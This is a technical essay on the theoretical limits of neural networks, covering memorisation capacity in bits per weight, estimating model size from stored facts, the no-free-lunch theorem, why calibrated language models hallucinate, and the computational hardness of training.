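The lookup packs many labels into the digits of one weight, much as the proofs of Turing completeness pack a tape into one number. Sixteen labels, for example, can be divided into four groups of four, with each group written as a binary fraction, so that yes, no, yes, yes becomes 0.1011. The network selects the fraction for the right group and reads its digits one at a time. It doubles the number, checks whether the result is at least 1, subtracts 1 if so, and repeats. All the groups share this digit reader. For N labels there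 are √N fractions of √N digits each, and the reader needs about √N steps, so the number of weights is proportional to √N.

Using more digits per weight cannot reduce the number of weights needed to memorise N points much below √N. In 1995 Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum showed that a relu network with W weights can produce every possible labelling of a set only if the set has at most about W² points, even if the weights have unlimited precision. Kajitsuka and Sato derive the same limit for transformers, so √N is the right order for both the upper and lower bounds.

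The theorem also assumes that the lists of numbers that represent different tokens are at least a certain distance apart. Eduardo Sontag showed in 1997 that if inputs can be arbitrarily close together, memorising N of them takes at least (N − 1)/2 weights. For real models, the precision of the weights matters more, because with a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

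### Did better training beat the linear estimates?

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues at Purdue University found in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that the width a trained transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute earlier estimates of linear growth to weak tuning and short training.

The facts were triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with the third item drawn at random. Three relations and between 15 and 16,640 entities gave between 45 and 49,920 facts. Every entity and relation had its own token. The model was a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and its width d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token.

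For each set of facts, Basareh and colleagues searched for the smallest width d at which the model got every fact right for 50 steps in a row. They tuned the learning rate, its schedule and several other settings with a Bayesian search, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. They ran 60 trials for each of two types of schedule, with three random starts per trial. Every step used the whole dataset, because unlucky random batches had caused setbacks that made the required width look larger. A run could last 40,000 steps, so a model could train on each fact up to 40,000 times, forty times as often as in the biography experiments.

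The smallest width rose from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. The best fit was

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

A statistical test rejected a straight line and a power law but not this curve. The evidence against a power law depends on the largest datasets, since the test did not reject one on datasets of up to 6,240 facts alone.

Tuning made a large difference. When the search covered only the learning rate and the batch size, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75, far faster than a logarithm. At least one earlier study can also fairly be criticized for training too briefly. Xingyu Lu and colleagues made 50 to 200 passes over their facts, although their own results kept improving up to about 1,000 passes.

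But the logarithm describes only the model's width, and most of the weights are in the embedding table, where a transformer looks up a list of d numbers for each token. Training sets these numbers like any other weights. Without the table, a one-layer model of this kind has 12d² + 15d weights. At d = 19 that is 4,617, while the table has more than 316,000, or 99% of the total.

The counting bound shows that the facts cannot all be stored outside the table. The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, since each answer is one of 16,640 entities. The 4,617 weights outside the table hold fewer than 150,000 bits, even at 32 bits each. Basareh and colleagues count every weight and get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight for the six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. That is close to the 2 bits per weight of the biography experiments, despite the longer training and more thorough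 search.

In fact, a constant capacity per weight predicts the logarithm. The table has about N/3 rows, because there are three facts per entity. If each weight holds c bits and the table is nearly the whole model, then

(N/3) × d × c ≈ N log₂(N/3), so d ≈ (3/c) log₂(N/3)

With c = 2.2 and N = 49,920, this gives a width of 19.1, and the measured width was 19. The number of rows in the table grows in proportion to the number of facts, so the width only has to grow as fast as the length of each answer in bits.

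Another of their experiments keeps the number of facts at 9,216 and varies the vocabulary. The last column below is the information in the facts divided by the total number of weights, calculated from the widths in their experiment.

| Entities | Relations | Smallest width | Weights in the table | Other weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6 | 55,302 | 522 | 2.2 |
| 576 | 16 | 38 | 22,496 | 17,898 | 2.1 |
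| 96 | 96 | 45 | 8,640 | 24,975 | 1.8 |

As the table shrinks, the rest of the model has to grow, and the capacity stays near 2 bits per weight. Adding layers also changes the capacity per weight very little. At a width of 8, the largest set that the model could memorise rose from 730 facts with one layer to 4,850 with sixteen. Counting all the weights, the capacity was about 2.0 bits per weight with one layer and 1.9 with sixteen.

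The earlier linear estimates of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Morris and colleagues also counted all the weights, so they are consistent with a logarithmic width. The new experiments strengthen the case that a transformer's capacity for facts grows in proportion to its total size, but they don't establish 2 bits per weight as a universal constant. Under the same procedure, storing 6,240 facts took a width of 14 in the older design but only 6 in a newer architecture, OLMo-3, which therefore held at least about 2.7 bits per weight.

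Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show how a transformer can store facts in its embedding table. In their construction, each person's row consists of blocks, one for each attribute, such as birthplace or occupation. The layers above only select the block needed to answer the question. Trained models developed something similar. When the researchers froze those layers and gave the model suitable rows for a new set of facts, it answered correctly. They state that this design uses about as many weights in total as designs that store the facts elsewhere.

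Putting facts in the table is useful because looking up a row takes very little computation. But to contain all the possible answers to chained questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", a row needs about R^k blocks, where R is the number of relations and k is the number of steps in the question. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model answering such questions in one pass must have either very long rows or a great deal of information in its other weights. Writing out the intermediate answers removes the need for either.

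### Rules take less room than the facts they cover

The counting bound limits how many independent facts a network can store. When some facts follow from others, a network can store the rule and derive them. Basareh and colleagues tested this with symmetric relations. If a is a sibling of b, then b is a sibling of a, so half of the facts imply the other half. With thorough tuning, models needed a smaller width for these facts than for random ones. With only the learning rate and batch size tuned, the structure gave no advantage, because training didn't find the more compact weights even though they existed.

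Song and Ye give a clearer example with division modulo a prime p, which is arithmetic on the numbers from 0 to p − 1 with wraparound. For p = 113 there are 12,656 possible questions, and they used half of them for training. Memorising those answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 weights at 0.785 bits per weight. Models slightly smaller than this still answered nearly all the training questions correctly, and nearly all the others as well. They could not have memorised the answers to the others, because those answers were not in the training data.

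In these experiments the saving in weights was modest, perhaps because gradient descent did not find the smallest solution. The saving can be far larger in principle, as with the parity of 41 bits, where a short rule replaces two trillion separate answers. So there is no fixed ratio between a network's size in bits and the number of questions it can answer.

Large language models have to compress their training data. At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, DeepSeek's V4-Pro could hold between 3.2 and 5.8 trillion bits. That is less than a fifth of a bit for each of its 33 trillion training tokens, far too little to store most of the text word for word. Morris and colleagues trained small models on web text and found that a model mostly memorised its dataset as long as the dataset fitted within its capacity. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the model memorised individual passages less and began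 to perform better on new text. They suggest that a full model has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If larger models can store more facts, one might be able to estimate a model's size from the facts it has stored, even when its developer keeps the size secret. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried this with 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. The hardest questions are about facts like the founding year of a little-known place or the research field of a computer scientist with few citations. A model can't derive these facts by reasoning, so it must have stored them to answer correctly.

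Li first tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. For these, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number in use. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li had found that an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a model of the same total size with 32 experts, which used under 9% of its weights at a time.

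Li's fitted line gives about 4.7 trillion weights for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is about 3.5 trillion, with a range from 1.1 to 11 trillion. Errors for individual models can be larger than these ranges suggest. The method assigns about 490 billion weights to an Nvidia model that has 70 billion, and 18 billion to a Meta model that has 109 billion. Only two models of known size support the line above a trillion weights.

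The results also depend on how the answers are scored. The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion weights and Claude Opus 4.6 has 5.3 trillion. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, challenged these figures and proposed changes to the questions and the scoring. In the revised version, Li removed 89 ambiguous questions and stopped subtracting points for wrong answers. The new estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 1.6 trillion. But without a penalty for wrong answers, a model that declines to answer when unsure scores lower than one that guesses. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion, a quarter of the estimate for Opus 4.5, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals.

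A more basic weakness is that the questions test very little of what a large model stores. The answers to 1,400 questions amount to perhaps 14,000 bits, which would fit into a network of several thousand weights. They indicate a large model's size only if they are a fair sample of everything it has stored, and that depends on the training data. Li finds that models recognise researchers whose names are attached to popular software far more often than equally cited colleagues. A developer that trained on more text about obscure people and places, or repeated it more often, would appear to have a bigger model. The method is therefore better at roughly ranking models by size than at measuring their size.

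Li's comparison across time bears more directly on the difference between facts and rules. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, open models of a given size improved by about 2 percentage points per month. On the obscure facts, the improvement across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 was about 0.1 points per month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this if better training can compress skills but not unrelated facts. However, newer models may refuse to answer more often, so the flat trend could hide some improvement in storage.

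## What can no network learn because the data do not determine it?

Even a network with ample storage cannot learn a fact that its training data neither contain nor imply. It can only guess, and its guesses are better when the missing fact follows a pattern.

### Irreducible error

Some error would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose that it rains on four out of five days with a certain barometer reading. A forecaster who sees only the barometer does best by always predicting rain, and is wrong on 20% of those days. If the forecaster gives probabilities instead, and the loss is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability given to what actually happened, the best forecast is an 80% chance of rain. Its average loss is

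0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

The entropy of the weather given the barometer reading is 0.72. More days of data make the estimate of 80% more precise, but they cannot bring the loss below this entropy. The same limit applies to language models, because many different words can follow "She ordered a". Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, include a constant term for this unavoidable loss.

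The error is irreducible only for a given input. A forecaster who also had a satellite image could do better.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Even when the outputs involve no randomness, a learner still has to predict them for inputs it has never seen. For example, there are 2^8 = 256 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the eight three-bit strings. If a learner has seen the correct outputs for every string except 110 and 111, four of these functions fit the data equally well, so the data do not determine whether it would be correct to predict 0 for 110 and 1 for 111.

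| Output for 110 | Output for 111 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

On average, one of the two predictions is correct. Any other pair of predictions gives the same average.

David Wolpert proved the general result in the 1990s. Averaged over all possible yes/no functions, every learner is right on 50% of the inputs it has not seen. The theorem leaves out the training inputs because the ability to reproduce them would distort the comparison (Wolpert, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, 2020). The average is 50% because, for every case in which a learner does well on unseen inputs, there is an inverse case in which it does equally badly (*Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008).

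The average in the no-free-lunch theorems treats all functions as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that a separate coin toss decided each output. The outputs a learner has seen then carry no information about the others, so it cannot learn to predict them. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) critically examines the assumption that all functions are equally likely.

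Real data have patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, point out that almost all functions in the no-free-lunch average are patternless, so nobody can describe them much more briefly than by listing their outputs. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all bit strings of a given length can be compressed by k bits or more, so the chance that coin tosses would produce a list of labels that can be shortened by 100 bits is at most 2^(−99). Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several image collections and data tables. Even after counting the bits needed for the weights and the decompression program, they saved enough to rule out coin tosses as the source of the labels.

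A short description also helps with unseen inputs. If a rule takes K bits to write down and n independent examples come from the same source as the new data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new data ≤ error on the examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a rule of 10,000 bits and a million examples, the last term is 0.06, so with 99% confidence a rule that fits all the examples is wrong on at most 6% of new cases. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures and trained image-recognition networks on them. Bounds of this type accounted for most of the networks' accuracy, although the pictures looked nothing like photographs.

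The no-free-lunch theorem is not much of an obstacle where the data have a pattern, but some facts follow no pattern. Knowing a million people's birthdays does not help a network work out the next person's. On facts like these, a network does about as badly as the theorem's average over all possible problems.

### Why a base model invents birthdays

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model that predicts text well must hallucinate at a certain rate about facts that follow no pattern.

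Suppose the training text contains a billion statements of someone's birthday, and 200 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people the text has not covered. This estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, assumes that any of the billion statements could equally well have come last, and a fifth of them would have been new if they had. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how many birthdays are missing from the text.

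A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur in the source. Training pushes a base model, which has only learned to predict text, towards calibration. Suppose the model gives its most probable responses a total probability of 70%, but they make up 80% of the text. Raising that total would lower its loss. In the example, a calibrated model states a birthday for an uncovered person about 20% of the time, as the source does. Nearly all these statements are false, because only one date in 365 is right.

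Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to questions and to sources that sometimes answer "I don't know". For birthdays they prove that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a birthday appearing only once, and δ now measures miscalibration. With N at a billion, s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.9%. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most 20.0%, so there is little room to improve the bound. It is much weaker for small datasets. A million examples guarantee only 8%, and ten thousand guarantee nothing.

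The rate applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training data, so people who ask mainly about celebrities should see fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala also exclude facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic, and facts that the text repeats. Most published articles are mentioned in several places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. When models do, there must be another cause, such as limited storage.

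Kalai and colleagues note that a model can abstain, and state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A database of questions and answers that outputs "I don't know" for everything else never makes a false statement, but it is not calibrated. In the example, it outputs "I don't know" in the 20% of cases where the source would give a birthday, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. Abstaining removes the false statements but not the data limit, since the system still can't supply those birthdays.

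Whether a model learns to abstain depends on how developers score it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give zero points for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. A random guess at a birthday therefore scores better than abstaining, by 1/365 of a point on average. The researchers propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the random birthday guess loses almost nine on average.

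Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More data cannot prevent this as long as the model keeps making new statements. But they assume, as Kalai and Vempala do, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This excludes inference, which can let a model make new statements that are always correct, for example when it adds two numbers it has never seen together.

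### Does computability theory make hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a broader conclusion with a different argument. It starts with any list of models that a computer program can generate, such as all models that run in polynomial time, and includes every stage of their training. It numbers these models h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and numbers all possible questions too. It then defines the correct answer to question i as something other than model hᵢ's answer to that question.

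| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of h₁ | yes | no | yes |
| Output of h₂ | no | no | yes |
| Output of h₃ | yes | yes | yes |
| "Correct" answer | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. This technique is called diagonalisation because the correct answers differ from the entries on the table's diagonal. If the correct answer to question i instead differs from the outputs of all the first i models, then model j is wrong on every question from question j onward, and therefore on infinitely many questions. More training data or a better architecture cannot prevent these errors.

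The proof is valid, but its correct answers were chosen to make these models fail and have no connection with anything people want to know. The theorem shows that every model is wrong about some possible truth, but it doesn't identify a useful truth that every model gets wrong. Each set of correct answers is computable, so some other program gives every answer in that set. Similarly, one version of the no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner fails at some task that another learner can do perfectly.

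A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still make errors extremely rarely. If people ask question i with probability 2^(−i), a model that fails on every question after the thirtieth has an error rate below one in a billion. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that with enough correct examples a learner can make the error rate as small as desired, whatever the truth is. Their result is no more practical than the one it answers, because the learner in the proof memorises the answers to all short questions, and with 27 characters there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of length 20. Neither theorem predicts how often a real model will be wrong, but the birthday argument does so for one type of fact only.

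A similar impossibility result was in the news in July 2026. Antipov (2026), in *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* ("Does AI really have no limits?"), reported that AI can never solve some problems, however much data it receives. The result comes from *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024), which *Nature Communications* published in 2026. The paper is about learning the frequencies and rates of decay that describe the behaviour of systems that change over time according to an unknown rule. For some broad classes of these systems, no algorithm that simply takes in more and more data converges to the right answer for every system in the class. Randomised algorithms cannot guarantee convergence with a probability above 50%, which the University of Cambridge summarised as "50/50".

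This is a data limit, and like the others it depends on what the learner may assume. If the system preserves volume as it evolves and the learner knows how smooth the rule is, Colbrook and colleagues have an algorithm that converges. They suggest that similar instability might help explain hallucinations, but as Antipov notes, they have not shown this.

### Can computation supply what the data lack?

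A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, seems to rule this out. Let W be an unknown fact, X the data, and Y anything computed from X, with or without random numbers. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the data reveal nothing about a person's birthday, no way of processing them will.

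Yet DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask where the megabytes of information in its weights came from, since a short program can contain both the rules of chess and the training method. The inequality still holds. The rules already determine the best moves in every position, but working them out takes an enormous amount of computation, which classical information theory doesn't account for.

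Finzi and colleagues therefore define information for a learner with limited time. Consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to possible datasets within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of the chosen program is called the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure a learner can extract in the time available. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that learner.

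Computation can increase both apparent randomness and structure. A pseudorandom generator might stretch 256 random bits into a million. The output has only 256 bits of entropy, but if the generator is good, the output looks like a million coin tosses to any learner that runs in polynomial time. (Such generators are generally assumed to exist, but this hasn't been proved.) The generator adds apparent randomness but almost no structure.

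Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata to see when structure appears. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The models received the first row and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Training loss | Apparent randomness | Structure learned |
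|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not fall | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Each rule takes only eight bits to write down. The first row determines the last, so the irreducible error is zero in all three cases, even for rule 30, where the models learned nothing. A loss that has stopped falling is therefore weak evidence that the remaining error is irreducible. The problem may be too hard to compute, or the training method may have missed a solution.

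The order of the data can also affect what a model learns, although it doesn't change the amount of information in the classical sense. Chess records that gave the final position before the moves were harder for models to predict than records in the usual order, but the models extracted more structure from them.

These measurements are estimates that depend on how well the models were trained. The theory establishes less than the measurements suggest, since Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the size of the data. They also stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task.

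Still, the distinction explains why self-play and proof search work. The rules of a game determine who wins, and the axioms of mathematics determine which proofs are valid, so a program can check its own attempts without new observations. Synthetic data, which models generate for further training, can help in the same way by spelling out what the existing data only imply, as a worked solution does for an arithmetic problem. The results of checking generated text against an experiment or an outside source are new data. Without such checks, a model whose data do not reveal a person's birthday can only guess it, however many biographies of that person it writes.

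## Is finding good weights hard for every algorithm?

Even when the data determine the answer, a learner still has to find it. In the worst case, finding it is very probably hard for every algorithm, including those that don't use gradients, though the proofs all rest on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Networks in practice mostly avoid the worst case, partly because they have many more weights than they need to fit their examples.

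### Fitting a network with two hidden units

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied nearly the smallest network with a nontrivial hidden layer. It has n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit. All three units are threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any weights make the network label every example in a given list correctly.

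Blum and Rivest proved that this problem is NP-complete. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Most theorists expect that no such algorithm exists.

The proof translates a problem known to be NP-complete into training examples. Given n people and a list of groups, the task is to divide the people into two teams so that no group is entirely on one team. Each person gets one input bit. The string of all zeros is labeled 1, each string with a single 1 is labeled 0, and each group's string, which has ones for its members, is labeled 1.

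Suppose for now that the output unit is on only when both hidden units are on. Take three people, A, B and C, and the groups {A, B} and {B, C}. Putting A and C on one team and B on the other splits both groups, and we can get the weights from the teams. If a, b and c are the input bits, the weighted sums are as follows.

| Input | Label | Unit 1: −a + 3b − c + ½ | Unit 2: 3a − b + 3c + ½ | Output |
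|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | −½ | 3½ | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 3½ | −½ | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | −½ | 3½ | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 2½ | 2½ | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 2½ | 2½ | 1 |

Conversely, any weights that fit the examples give a valid division. Each single-person string must turn off at least one hidden unit, so that person goes on team 1 if the string turns off unit 1, and on team 2 otherwise. If A and B both landed on team 1, unit 1 would be off for 100 and 010 but on for 000, whose label is 1. The earlier argument about parity without a hidden layer, with the signs reversed, shows that unit 1 would then also be off for 110, so the network would get 110 wrong. With the group {A, C} added, no division works, so no weights fit. A few extra examples on additional inputs force the output unit to behave as assumed.

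Settling for an approximate fit does not help in the worst case. In 2006 Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra showed this for a single threshold unit with slightly noisy labels. Even if some weights get 99% of the examples right, finding weights that get 51% right is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

In these theorems, the network is fixed and the examples vary. Blum and Rivest's examples are easy to fit if the network has one hidden unit for each string labelled 1. Each unit has a weight of +1 where its string has a one and −1 where it has a zero, and a bias that turns it on only for an exact match. These weights can be read off the examples without any search, but the resulting network is a lookup table and doesn't help with new inputs.

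### Exact training with real-valued weights

The networks that people actually train have, in theory, real-valued weights, which makes even checking a solution awkward. If the examples force a weight x to satisfy x² = 2, no finite decimal can express it exactly. Repeated squaring is worse, because squaring k times starting from 2 produces a number with about 2^k binary digits.

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, identified the complexity class of such problems. The existential theory of the reals, ∃ℝ, contains every problem that can be translated in polynomial time into the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of ∃ℝ problems, lists training as the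 problem of deciding whether, given data points, an architecture, a cost function and a threshold, any weights bring the total error below the threshold.

The reduction works in the opposite direction, turning equations into a network and its training examples. Constraints of the forms x = 1, x + y = z and xy = 1 are enough to express the general problem, and the network's weights can serve as the unknowns. The networks in Abrahamsen and colleagues' hardness proof have two layers of weights and linear activations, so a signal is multiplied by each weight along its path. If a path has weights x and y, an example with input 1 on that path and target 1 forces xy = 1. Similarly, if weights x, y and z lead into one hidden unit whose outgoing weight is not zero, the input (1, 1, −1) with target 0 forces x + y = z.

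That construction needs an architecture with carefully chosen missing connections, which nobody would use. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that training is ∃ℝ-complete even for fully connected networks with two inputs, two outputs and a single hidden layer of relu units. With two inputs, the examples are points on a plane, and they can fix where the network's function has its creases while leaving some slopes free to act as unknowns.

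Training can be even harder with smooth activation functions. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) shows that it is then as hard as solving equations that contain the activation function. For functions such as the exponential, there may be no algorithm that solves every case.

Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why neural networks succeed where methods with discrete parameters fail. This seems doubtful for real networks, whose weights have 16 or 32 bits. With fixed precision, a list of all the network's weights is short enough to check directly, so the problem is in NP. The result still shows that it is unreasonable to expect exact minimisation from a training method.

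### A cipher that no known learner can predict

Cryptography gives strong reasons to think that learning can be hard even when the architecture isn't fixed and the learner can choose any network, or use no network at all.

AES, a cipher widely used on the internet, turns a block of 128 bits into another block of 128 bits using a secret 128-bit key. For a fixed key, the function to be learned maps the input block to the first bit of the encrypted block. A circuit of about 30,000 logic gates computes this function, and relu units can imitate each gate. For bits x and y, relu(x + y − 1) computes AND, and the earlier construction for parity computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network of moderate size, with the key built into its biases, therefore represents the function exactly.

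The 230 examples are also almost certainly enough to identify the key. A wrong key predicts the right bit for about half of all random blocks, so it fits all 230 examples with a probability of about 2^(−230). There are 2^128 keys, so the chance that at least one wrong key fits all the examples is about 2^(−102).

Finding the right key, however, could take ten trillion years on a machine that tried a billion billion keys per second, and no known attack is much faster. No one knows an efficient way to predict the bit for new blocks without finding the key, either. A learner that was right 60% of the time would itself be a successful attack, because it would distinguish AES from coin tosses. An attacker could train it on some of the blocks and test it on the rest, then compare its score with the roughly 50% that every learner gets on coin tosses.

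Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant turned this idea into theorems in 1989. They proved that an efficient learner for networks of threshold units with some constant number of layers would break the RSA cryptosystem, whatever form the learner's predictions took. In 2006 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov reached networks with one hidden layer. For any fixed power ε > 0, n^ε hidden units suffice for hardness, assuming that certain problems about short vectors in lattices are hard. (A large quantum computer would break RSA, but no efficient quantum algorithm for these lattice problems is known.)

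Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi went further in 2021. They showed that no efficient algorithm learns relu networks whose number of hidden units grows with the number of inputs, however slowly, if pseudorandom generators can be secure when each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. They also showed that shallow relu networks are hard to learn when the inputs come from a normal distribution, so the difficulty does not depend on unusual inputs.

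All this assumes more than P ≠ NP, and it probably has to. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes work by Kothari and Livni on agnostic learning, where the examples need not match any function in the class perfectly. They showed that, for a given distribution of inputs, a class of functions is efficiently learnable in this way exactly when an efficient test can distinguish labels that correlate with some function in the class from labels set by coin tosses. A later result shows that agnostic learning would be feasible if NP problems were easy on average. Proving it infeasible would therefore also prove that NP problems are hard on average, which nobody knows how to do.

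The hardness applies to an algorithm that must be able to learn any function a small network can compute. Cryptographers designed AES to hide its key from anyone who sees examples, and there is no comparable reason for photographs or English sentences to be hard to predict.

### Why training usually reaches a low loss

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 small photographs random labels and trained standard image networks on them. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned every label. Training a large enough network to fit even random labels is evidently not hard in practice.

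Simon Du and colleagues explained part of this in 2018. Their network has one hidden layer of relu units, of which only the hidden weights are trained. Let r be the list of the network's current errors on its n training examples. When the squared loss is ½(r₁² + … + r_n²), a small step of gradient descent changes the errors to approximately

new r = r − ηKr

Each entry K_ij of the n × n matrix K is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights on examples i and j. It measures how much a correction for one example changes the output for the other. Suppose there are two examples, and K has 1 on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. At η = 0.5, each step multiplies the sum of the two errors by 0.25 and their difference by 0.75. After 20 steps, the difference is 0.3% of its initial value.

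In general K changes as the weights move, so the argument could fail. But in a very wide network, small changes to many weights add up, so no single weight has to move far and K stays almost constant. Arthur Jacot and colleagues named this K the neural tangent kernel in the same year. If no two inputs are parallel, every combination of errors shrinks at some positive rate, and the training loss falls exponentially towards zero.

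These proofs require networks far wider than those used in practice. The proof by Du and colleagues needs on the order of n⁶/λ⁴ hidden units, where λ is the slowest rate in K (0.5 in the example). For a thousand examples, that is at least 10^18 units even if λ is 1. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song proved a similar theorem for deep networks in 2019. The width it requires is polynomial in the number of examples and layers, but the power of n is above twenty. Later proofs reduced the requirement, in some cases to one layer of width proportional to n.

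A more serious limitation than width is that when the weights hardly move, the hidden units compute almost the same features at the end of training as at the random start, so training only finds a good way of combining them. Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved in 2019 that such a method cannot efficiently learn even a single relu unit with normally distributed inputs, because either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In the same year, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found that the exact kernel of an infinitely wide network reached 77% accuracy on a standard set of photographs, about six points below the corresponding finite network. Real networks evidently change their features during training, and the tangent-kernel theorems do not cover the benefit of those changes.

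The theorems also apply only to the training loss. They hold for any labels, including the encrypted bits in the AES example. A wide enough network would fit all 230 of them, but there is no reason to expect it to do better than a coin toss on the next block. Extra weights therefore make it easy to fit the training bits, but they don't remove the cryptographic obstacle to predicting new ones.

### Bad local minima

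An older worry was that gradient descent would get trapped in a bad local minimum, a weight setting that no small change can improve although much better settings exist. Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1996 that the number of bad local minima can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for a single unit with an S-shaped activation. But Kenji Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that deep networks with linear activations have none under squared loss.

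In 2018 Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir used a small relu network to generate labels and trained another of the same size to match them, so a perfect solution was guaranteed to exist. They proved with computer assistance that bad local minima exist for networks of 6 to 20 hidden units, even with normally distributed inputs and unlimited data. In their experiments, training quite often ended in one of these minima, and more often for larger networks. This became far rarer when the trained network had one or two more units than the label-generating network.

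Adding units doesn't remove every trap. A relu network of any width can have all its hidden units off for every training example. Small changes to their weights then don't affect the output, so the gradient for those weights is zero. But a unit with random starting weights and no bias is off for a given input about half the time, so the probability that 100 units are all off for it is below 10^(−30). Training a wide network from a random start usually reaches a low training loss without getting stuck in traps.

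### What the proofs of autumn 2026 changed

P versus NP is still open. The NP-completeness of training still holds, because its proof relies on a translation between problems, not on an estimate of how long those problems take to solve. After OpenAI's first large release of proofs in October, Computational Complexity noted that none of them brought P versus NP closer to being settled.

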